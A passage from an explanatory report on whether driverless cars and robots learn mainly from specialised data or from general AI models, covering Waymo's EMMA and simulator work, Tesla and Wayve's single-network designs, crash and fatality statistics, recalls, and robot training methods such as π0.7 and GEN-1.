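Waymo also distils a simulator and a critic from the same large model. The simulator creates traffic that reacts to the car, which a replayed recording can't do, and the critic grades the driving. Together they let the driving model practise by trial and error, with rewards and penalties, for billions of simulated miles. The critic also flags poor driving in recordings from the real fleet. Waymo then generates a better response to each flagged event, trains the driving model on it, tests the updated model in the simulator and releases it after a safety review. Waymo's cars have now driven far more miles without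 a driver than its human drivers recorded.

### How much Gemini helps

The best public evidence about Gemini's contribution comes from EMMA, a research model that Waymo never used to drive its taxis. Hwang and colleagues built EMMA by further training the smallest of Google's first Gemini models on driving. EMMA receives camera images, a written command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written out as numbers, and it replies in text. In one example, it replies with 25 positions for the next five seconds, from 83 centimetres to 32 metres ahead of the car. The team used plain text so that EMMA could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned.

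They also tried doing without the general model, which is close to the natural test of the mixed answer. They trained the same network on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, from different starting points, and measured how far its planned path was from the one the human driver took:

| What the network had learned before nuScenes | Average error over 3 seconds | Error at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
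| Nothing (random settings) | 0.37 m | 0.63 m |
| Gemini's general training | 0.32 m | 0.54 m |
| Gemini's training and Waymo's own driving data | 0.29 m | 0.48 m |

Gemini's general training cut the average error by 14%, and Waymo's driving data cut it by another 9%. The 14% may overstate how much general training would help Waymo, because the nuScenes training set holds only about six hours of driving, while Waymo's own planning dataset holds more than 200,000. The table doesn't include a network trained from scratch on all of those hours, so it can't show whether Waymo needs Gemini.

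The test is also easy. A simple program that extrapolates from the car's recent motion, without looking at the road, had an average error of 0.35 metres, lower than that of the version of EMMA trained from scratch. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the car's past path is enough for many of the scenes. A difference of a few centimetres in such scenes is little evidence of how well a system would handle a burning vehicle.

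On a larger Waymo dataset, the specialised models did better against EMMA. Predicting five seconds ahead, MotionLM had an error of 0.70 metres and Wayformer, another specialised model, 0.63, against 0.68 for EMMA trained on the same data. EMMA beat Wayformer only after it had also trained on Waymo's internal driving recordings, which brought its error down to 0.61. EMMA's results are still impressive, because it had only camera images and the car's past motion, while MotionLM worked from object positions and road layouts that lidar and human labellers had helped to prepare.

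EMMA's error fell further, to 0.54 metres, when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path. In a separate experiment on the internal data, naming the important objects and stating a decision, such as "keep speed, then brake", both improved the driving. Describing the weather, the time of day and the type of road made no difference.

EMMA's most suggestive results are individual examples. It slowed for a squirrel although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels, and it planned paths around a ladder and a bag of rubbish on a freeway. Hwang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often EMMA handles unusual scenes correctly.

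The paper is frank about why EMMA could not simply replace the existing system:

- It considers at most four frames of video, so it has little memory of what has just happened.
- It can't use lidar or radar.
- Its written explanation may not match the path it chooses, which makes its decisions hard to check.
- Testing it in simulation requires generating realistic camera images, which costs far more than simulating only the positions of cars.
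- It is slow. A version that the team modified for speed, partly by removing the written reasoning, handled three frames a second. A car on a freeway at 65 miles an hour travels nearly ten metres between one frame and the next.

Removing the reasoning to gain speed means giving up part of what made a general model attractive. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA's makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. By August 2026 Waymo had settled on a division of labour in which the model trained using Gemini gives the car "hints" while faster networks handle the moment-to-moment driving. It had found that vision-language models are very good at high-level reasoning, such as interpreting a police officer's hand signals at a crash, but too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a general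 model raised accuracy by choosing among a specialist's answers.

It is unclear how much the hints help, because Waymo's posts give examples involving burning vehicles and police officers but no data on how the cars perform without them. The hints should help at roadworks, where a car has to interpret cones, signs and workers together. Yet on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and California soon barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The fault may have been in another part of the system, but roadworks remain an unsolved problem for Waymo's cars even with Gemini.

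### Simulating what the fleet has never seen

Waymo also uses a general model in its simulator. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, generates three-dimensional scenes that a user can move through. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it made by training Genie 3 further on driving. Ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so the extra training taught the model to produce them alongside its camera images.

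An engineer can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can change the car's actions, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding, or change the layout by moving other vehicles, traffic signals or the road itself. They can also write a prompt to change the weather or the time of day, or to create an entire scene. Waymo has simulated a tornado, an elephant, a street full of floodwater and floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video from Norway or Death Valley into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

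Waymo contrasts this with simulators trained only on a company's own road recordings, which cover a limited range of experience. If a fleet has never recorded an elephant, its data can't teach a simulator what one looks like. The World Model is an example of general knowledge reaching a car through its training. The model doesn't have to run on board, but longer scenes still took so much computation that Waymo made a more efficient variant for them.

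It is harder to know whether the simulated scenes are accurate in the respects that matter. A flood can look convincing even if the water's depth or the behaviour of nearby drivers is wrong. Waymo's announcement shows many scenes but includes no measurement of whether training in them made the cars safer. The simulator is probably the most promising use of a general model in driving so far, but it has less public evidence behind it than the other uses.

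### Tesla and Wayve's single network

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives the clearest reasons for using a single network. His main reason, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), is that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car may come to a large puddle on a two-way road. It should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but if the driver can see a long way and nothing is coming, it makes sense to go round. To program this, engineers would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of using the wrong lane, then do the same for thousands of other small conflicts. Elluswamy called these conflicts "mini-trolley problems" in a post that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes. Tesla's system instead learns the trade-offs from how people drive.

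Elluswamy's other reasons for using a single network are about engineering. When perception and planning are separate, information gets lost between them, particularly about how uncertain the perception was. A single network also always takes the same time to respond, whereas software that branches may be slow at the wrong moment. But training the network is a very hard learning problem. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, it could easily learn a false connection, for instance that cars brake because tree branches are waving.

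Tesla relies on its customers' cars to avoid this. They produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, far more than Tesla could store, so software in the cars picks out unusual events to send back. Elluswamy shows one result in which a car ahead loses its grip on a wet road, slides away from the Tesla's path, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla brakes firmly while the other car is still sliding away, when a rule that reacted only to objects on a collision course would not yet have triggered the brakes.

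Wayve makes a similar argument with more emphasis on new places. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that every drive contains something new, so a car must be able to reason about what it hasn't seen. He conceded that with unlimited data a driving network would amount to a lookup table, but nobody could collect that much data. To handle this long tail of rare situations, Kendall proposes learning from more varied data and training the network to predict how a scene will develop. Wayve (2026) reports driving in more than 500 cities in a year without adjusting its system to any of them, including 219 where it had no local data. This is good evidence that the system copes with unfamiliar streets, but it doesn't show how often a person had to take over.

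The companies differ most visibly in their equipment:

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Whatever the carmaker fits, from cameras alone to all three |
| Maps | Detailed maps, as one input among several | Ordinary navigation maps | No detailed maps |
| Driving software | Two networks feeding a decoder, plus a separate check | One network | One network with a "safety expert sub-system" |
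| Described sources of knowledge | Driving data, Gemini, Genie 3 | Recordings from customers' cars | Driving data from more than 70 countries |

As the bottom row shows, Waymo says it uses outside general models, while Tesla and Wayve mostly describe networks that learned from driving. This is surprising because Tesla and Wayve have a reputation for betting on AI in the style of the big language-model companies, and Waymo is supposedly the old-fashioned one. Tesla's network can answer questions in plain English, so it must have learned from some text, but in his talks Elluswamy credits the fleet's data for the driving. A "foundation model for driving" that learned mostly from driving is still a narrow system.

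### Waymo's case against a shortcut

In August 2026 Waymo argued publicly that better AI would not give its rivals a quick route to driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, set out the argument in ten lessons and explained them in an Axios interview, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Thirumalai starts from the point that even the largest models still make things up, and a car can't undo a mistake and try again.

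Cameras read signs, lidar measures shape, and radar works through fog and heavy rain, so each sensor covers for another's weakness. Waymo found that the cars saw much better with all three than with any of them missing. Thirumalai argues that no amount of intelligence helps with something the sensors didn't pick up. Musk, however, has called lidar "a fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Waymo defends its detailed maps on similar grounds, saying that they store the permanent layout of the road, which helps the car when visibility is poor and lets it use its computing power on whatever has changed.

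If a single network turns pixels into steering, engineers can't easily see why it did what it did, so Waymo also wants parts that they can test separately and a check on every path. The last lesson is for companies that start with driver assistance and hope to improve it until no driver is needed, an approach Waymo calls a "false summit". The person behind the wheel handles awkward situations, sometimes without noticing, so there is no record of how the system would have handled them alone.

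Waymo has an obvious interest in these lessons, which closely match what it already has: lidar-equipped cars, maps and a record of 200 million driverless miles. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favor its biggest advantage. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads several of the lessons as a rebuke to Tesla, though they never name it. The lessons could still be right. Waymo has tried pure end-to-end systems, a test few other companies could have run, and decided that they didn't meet its safety standard at its scale, but it hasn't published the comparison.

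Tesla has a good answer to the complaint that end-to-end networks are black boxes. Elluswamy (2026) points out in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that such a network can output more than steering, including the positions of vehicles, a three-dimensional model of the scene and an explanation in words. These outputs help engineers find faults. If the car parks too close to another, for example, they can check whether the network got the distance wrong. The outputs are weaker as a guarantee, because Hwang and colleagues found with EMMA that nothing ensures that the explanation agrees with the action.

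The strongest reply to Waymo is its own history. Over more than 15 years it has moved from many modules to a few, from hand-chosen variables to learned ones, and from training parts separately to training them together. Each step brought it closer to its rivals' design. In its third lesson, Waymo praises letting data replace "brittle human priors", which is the same idea as the bitter lesson. Understanding AI notes that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's, and that Waymo could always remove the encoder if it stopped being useful. The finding that vision-language models are too slow also applies only to the models and chips of 2026. Tesla was running taxis without drivers or lidar in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026, so such a system can at least operate.

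The convergence also runs in the other direction. Wayve's own diagram includes a safety sub-system, although Kendall warns that hybrids of rules and learning can combine the worst of both. Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more such parts as it prepares for commercial service, because large networks are slow, error-prone and hard to debug for every company.

Waymo's case seems strong on the need for safety evidence and weaker on how the car should be designed. Any company that wants to remove the driver has to show that its car is safe without one. A better network doesn't change that, though it may get the company to the testing stage years sooner. Whether the car also needs lidar, detailed maps and separate modules is an open engineering question, and the answer could change as sensors get cheaper and networks get faster.

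### Which answer the design history fits

For driving within limits, the history mostly fits the specialist-first answer. Waymo's early service in Phoenix used no general model, and over the next few years the company mainly adopted the methods behind language models rather than the models themselves. If Tesla's or Wayve's network proves safe without a driver, and its driving skill comes from driving data, that will also support the specialist-first answer, whatever the companies call their models.

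The mixed answer describes where Waymo is heading. The company brought in Gemini and Genie 3 for scenes that its fleet rarely or never encounters. It would have to handle those scenes to go from a taxi service in mapped cities to a car that can drive anywhere. But Waymo's use of general models doesn't show that it needs them. The only published test that removed Gemini used a small model on easy roads, and performance fell modestly.

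Driverless cars give less support to the view that only general AI will solve narrow autonomous systems, because their design has improved step by step for 17 years, and general models arrived late and in supporting roles. That view could still be right about cars that can drive wherever a person can, since no company has built one yet.

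## How complete and how safe is driverless driving now?

On the city streets where its taxis run, Waymo now meets most of the standard for solving driving within limits. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they haven't driven enough miles to show how their death rate compares, and they get help from a person about once every 200 miles. Freeways are still a problem for them, and driving without limits remains unsolved.

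### Driverless and supervised services

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, about 51 million more than at the end of March, according to the company's published safety data. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of those miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not disclose the size of its fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that it had roughly 4,000 cars in October.

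Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 4.08 million driverless rides and drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. An empty car still has to drive safely, so the empty miles are evidence about driving, but including them overstates how much travel the service provides.

Tesla's mileage needs more careful interpretation, because most cars that run its software have a driver who must supervise. As of July, the company claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" for its unsupervised taxis (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is not a standard category of crash, and 380,000 miles is very little. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average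 driver would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance, and would have none about a fifth of the time. By August, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

Wayve has further to go. When it began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, it had fewer than 20 cars, each with a licensed operator on board to monitor it, according to The Citizen's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run taxis with nobody at the wheel.

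Waymo has the best-documented safety record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They had to limit the comparison to Waymo because the other companies operating in the United States release few mileage figures or none.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

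A raw comparison of crash counts would make driverless cars look much worse than they are, because human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Until June 2025, US regulators required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact. Human drivers don't report to the police some 60% of crashes that only damage property, or about 32% of those that injure someone.

Waymo deals with this by adjusting the human crash rate upward. It takes police-reported crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties where it operates, then adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. By this measure, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or 3 crashes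 where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused.

Teoh and colleagues removed Waymo's trivial crashes instead of adjusting the human figure. They read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 64 of Waymo's crashes met or might have met this standard. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint and its central judgement is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

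For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two methods reach that result from very different human benchmarks:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles, insurers' benchmark | Reduction on Waymo's benchmark | Reduction on insurers' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
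| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 100%, from very few miles |

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the insurers'. Much of the gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo's figure focuses on the dense streets where its taxis work, while the insurers' covers the whole urban area. Comparing Waymo's broad count of its injury crashes with the insurers' lower human rate would be unfair to Waymo, because only Waymo's count includes very minor injuries. Even then, Waymo's overall rate would be 55% lower. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, but Waymo's rate is lower under any reasonable choice.

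Waymo's researchers had already published peer-reviewed comparisons using less data. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes of this type, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and in most of these another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was hit in 13 and hit the other vehicle in two.

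Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

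Empty taxis have nobody inside to hurt, which lowers Waymo's injury rate without any better driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

A more serious objection is that the benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a system could beat the average and still be less safe than a careful driver. Nobody can calculate careful drivers' crash rate directly, because there is no good data on how many miles they drive. But for them to match Waymo's injury rate, bad driving would have to account for roughly four-fifths of human injury crashes.

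Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That is higher than the human rate of 4.06, but the two are not directly comparable because the state counts any contact, while the human rate covers only crashes reported to the police. The state figure is more useful for tracking Waymo over time. Hubbard notes that it was the lowest in seven quarters, and his totals imply a rate of about 10 per million miles in the quarter before.

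### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet were exactly that deadly, its chance of driving *n* million miles without a death would be e^(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 275. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

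At its spring pace, Waymo passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but not without deaths. Reyes Law's *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash* counts three fatal crashes involving its cars up to August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died, as Shaban reported.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, which the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
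- The third was in Dallas in August 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that Waymo was not to blame.

The human figure includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out crashes that Waymo didn't cause would bias the comparison.

The RAND figure does need a different correction. It counts deaths per mile of all traffic, whereas Waymo's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars is in, even as one of six vehicles. The matching human figure is how often a human-driven car is in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 such cases in 222 billion miles on non-freeway city roads, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The same statistical method then gives the mileage needed for each number of fatal crashes:

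| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed if it is 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo needs 352 million miles, given three fatal crashes and the fairer human rate. At its spring pace it would have reached that in late November 2026, but a fourth fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 416 million. The evidence on deaths is encouraging but borderline. Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality comparison because it says it hasn't driven enough miles.

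The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant. Waymo keeps changing its software and adding new places, so some of those miles were driven by an earlier version of the system. The calculation is not yet worth doing for Tesla, since 380,000 miles is only about 0.14% of 275 million.

### What remote assistance does

Waymo's cars in California received remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. Remote assistants advise the cars rather than drive them. Hubbard puts the rate at 4 per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles, unchanged from the previous quarter. At that rate, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year would call for help 49 times.

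Advice is useful when the car has time to wait, for instance behind a lorry that might be parked or about to move, but not when a child runs into the road. The car must also detect that it needs help. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request advice.

Remote assistance makes the crash figures harder to interpret. The cars get help thousands of times more often than they have injury crashes. If one request in a thousand would have ended in an injury crash without help, Waymo would have had 4.9 more injury crashes per million miles, which alone exceeds its human benchmark of 3.77. The real proportion is probably much smaller, because a car that got no answer would usually stay stopped and block traffic. Still, the safety record reflects the cars and their remote helpers together. Nobody watches each car continuously, so it is fair to call the driving "unattended",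 but the service relies on human judgement many times a day.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

Some crashes tell us little about the long tail. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes the federal investigation that the crash prompted. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). A child hidden by a parked car is a familiar hazard, and the main issue is how slowly a car should pass a school at drop-off time. Three other failures are more informative, because the cars made choices that a careful driver would not have made.

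US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo stopped at a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. In its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before. In December Waymo issued a recall to update the software on 3,067 vehicles.

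A month later it happened again in Austin, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal crash investigators, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past when it should have stayed stopped. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

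The flooding problem emerged on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, it first narrowed the operational design domain to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. Floodwater still caught several cars in Atlanta in May, one of which needed recovery, and Waymo paused its service there while its engineers continued to work on a permanent fix. Waymo had presented simulated floods in February, so it had already considered the hazard.

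Freeway construction zones have been the hardest problem to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

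Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a zone by mistake. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA, although Hubbard dates the return to the end of July and says it was gradual. The Burlingame incident happened only a few months later and led California to bar the cars from its freeways.

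### Are the fixes running out?

If the long tail were nearly exhausted, new faults should become rarer with each million miles. Three recalls in about seven months are too few to show a trend. A steady flow of recalls would not prove that the cars had stopped improving either, because a growing fleet keeps meeting new kinds of event. Under the earlier model with *a* at 2, going from 300 million miles to 1.2 billion would double the number of kinds met. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so its fleet could reach 1.2 billion miles quite soon.

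The other indicators are mixed. California's collision rate has fallen, but requests for remote assistance stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles over two quarters. This flat rate could mean the software has stopped improving in this respect, or that improvements in familiar areas are offsetting harder driving in new ones. Teoh and colleagues favour something like the second explanation for crashes, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers has stayed roughly level while its territory has grown.

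The repeated failures are more worrying than the number of recalls. After Waymo's first fix for each hazard, its cars failed at the same hazard again. Even a learner that only memorised would not fail twice at the same kind of event, so either the fixes were incomplete or "a school bus" and "a construction zone" each cover many kinds of event. Koopman's example of the hand-held stop sign suggests the second explanation. Construction zones vary greatly, and Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through them more than 10,000 times a day, so even a very rare misreading will recur.

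These are all common hazards. In the Atlanta bus incident the car initially stopped, and in the April flood the car detected the water, so the problem was the response, not simply the detection. This somewhat supports the view that the last part of driving requires common sense. It doesn't show that the common sense has to come from general AI, because engineers can teach a narrow system not to enter floodwater. But it is difficult to teach the system enough such lessons, in enough variations, before it needs them.

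Restricting where the cars go can make them safer without making them more capable. Excluding roads that might flood helps Waymo satisfy the standard within limits but moves it further from driving without limits. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, so they matter too. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The published crash data come from places with no appreciable snowfall. Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026. If its cars keep running there when it snows, the winter will test them in a condition that neither their safety record nor the human benchmark covers.

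## Are robots learning useful work from robot data or from general models?

Robots learn to move mostly from recordings of physical work, while general models help them recognise objects and follow instructions. Some of the biggest recent gains came from recordings of people rather than robots. Robots now pack parcels and fold laundry for paying customers, and remote staff step in when something goes wrong. Homes are much harder. In a 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes, a leading humanoid robot completed 56% of its tasks.

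### From factories to homes

Conventional factory robots don't learn. Engineers model the machine mathematically, use the model to design a controller, and program the movements for each job. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as efficient in structured, predictable places but slow to adapt, because each new job requires new programming. Factories have used such robots since the early 1960s and keep them fast and reliable by controlling the robots' surroundings.

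An engineer could program a robot to do a single household action in one kitchen, but there are far too many combinations of objects, rooms and habits to program them all. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from a robotics company, gives some simple examples. A robot has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even when both are in a pile of dirty dishes it has never seen. It also has to put shoes in the closet, where they belong, and not on the bed.

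Packing online orders falls between factory work and housework, because the workstation stays the same but the goods vary and the packaging is often soft. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), the packing-robot company Ultra describes this variety as a long tail of problems that conventional automation was too rigid to handle.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many developers now try to handle this variety with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A good example is Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), which builds on Gemma 3, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that Google had already trained. Gemma could tell a mug from a bowl but had never controlled a robot arm, so the team added an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million parameters that generates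 movements.

The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written prompt. The prompt names the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler". The action expert then produces a sequence of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model receives new input and plans another sequence, so it can correct the robot's movements two or three times a second.

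There are usually several good ways to make a movement. If half the recordings show a hand reaching round the left of a bottle and half show it reaching round the right, a network that learned the average would knock the bottle over. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, engineers take a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ω*, and mix them into *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1. From this mixture, the network learns to predict the difference between *a* and *ω*, which is the direction from the noise to the real movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and takes five steps in the predicted direction. Depending on the noise it starts from, it should produce either the left movement or the right one, rather than their average.

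Most training examples have traditionally come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records data from the cameras and joints. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the model predicts the next movement, a program compares the prediction with what the operator did, and the difference determines how to adjust the model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The technical paper *π0.5* (2025) describes 280,000 training steps on a broad mixture of data, followed by 80,000 steps that concentrated on successful recordings from homes.

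A robot that only imitates will pick up its operator's slowness and mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6, which learned from its own attempts as well as from imitation. It used reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts make similar behaviour more likely. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 on recordings of these practised robots, including their failures. They labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. To get good work from the finished model, they prompt it for a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

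The labels made a large difference. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model on laundry recordings, starting with the best 30% and adding progressively worse ones. The model kept improving as the data grew when it had the labels, but the extra recordings could make it worse when it didn't.

The single π0.7 model matched separate versions of π\*0.6 that had each practised one job, such as making espresso, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did. This is evidence against the claim that the best systems must specialise. But π0.7 learned partly from recordings from those specialised models, so specialised training still contributed to the result.

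### What each kind of data contributes

Physical Intelligence ran the most useful test of where a robot's abilities come from. It trained several versions of π0.5, each without one part of the data, and asked the robot to move named objects into a drawer:

| Data left out of training | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
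| Laboratory recordings from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Recordings from fixed robot arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Robot recordings mattered most, even when they came from other kinds of robot. Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but raised success by 20 percentage points with unfamiliar ones, mainly because the robot picked the right object more often. In longer cleaning tasks, leaving out web data had no statistically significant effect. The numbers are somewhat noisy, and the full model oddly did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones.

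The test probably understates the value of a general model. Every version of π0.5 started from a vision-language model already trained on internet data, and the experiment removed only the web data added later. To test the mixed answer properly, the company would also have to train a version from random initial weights.

π0.7 provides another clue. It can use a separate image generator, which learned from web images and videos, to draw what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. The robot then tries to make the scene match the picture. In one test, the robot recordings showed food going from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical to success. Here, general knowledge helped the robot avoid repeating the habit in its data.

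Generalist, another robotics company, offers the best evidence that robots can do without a language model's knowledge. It trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on half a million hours of physical activity, recorded by people wearing low-cost devices. These recordings included no robots. The company then gave the model about an hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | GEN-0 without the earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
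|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the two versions of GEN-0, the previous model, shows the value of learning from other physical work first. GEN-1's further improvement is harder to explain, because Generalist changed the amount of data, the computation and the training methods at the same time.

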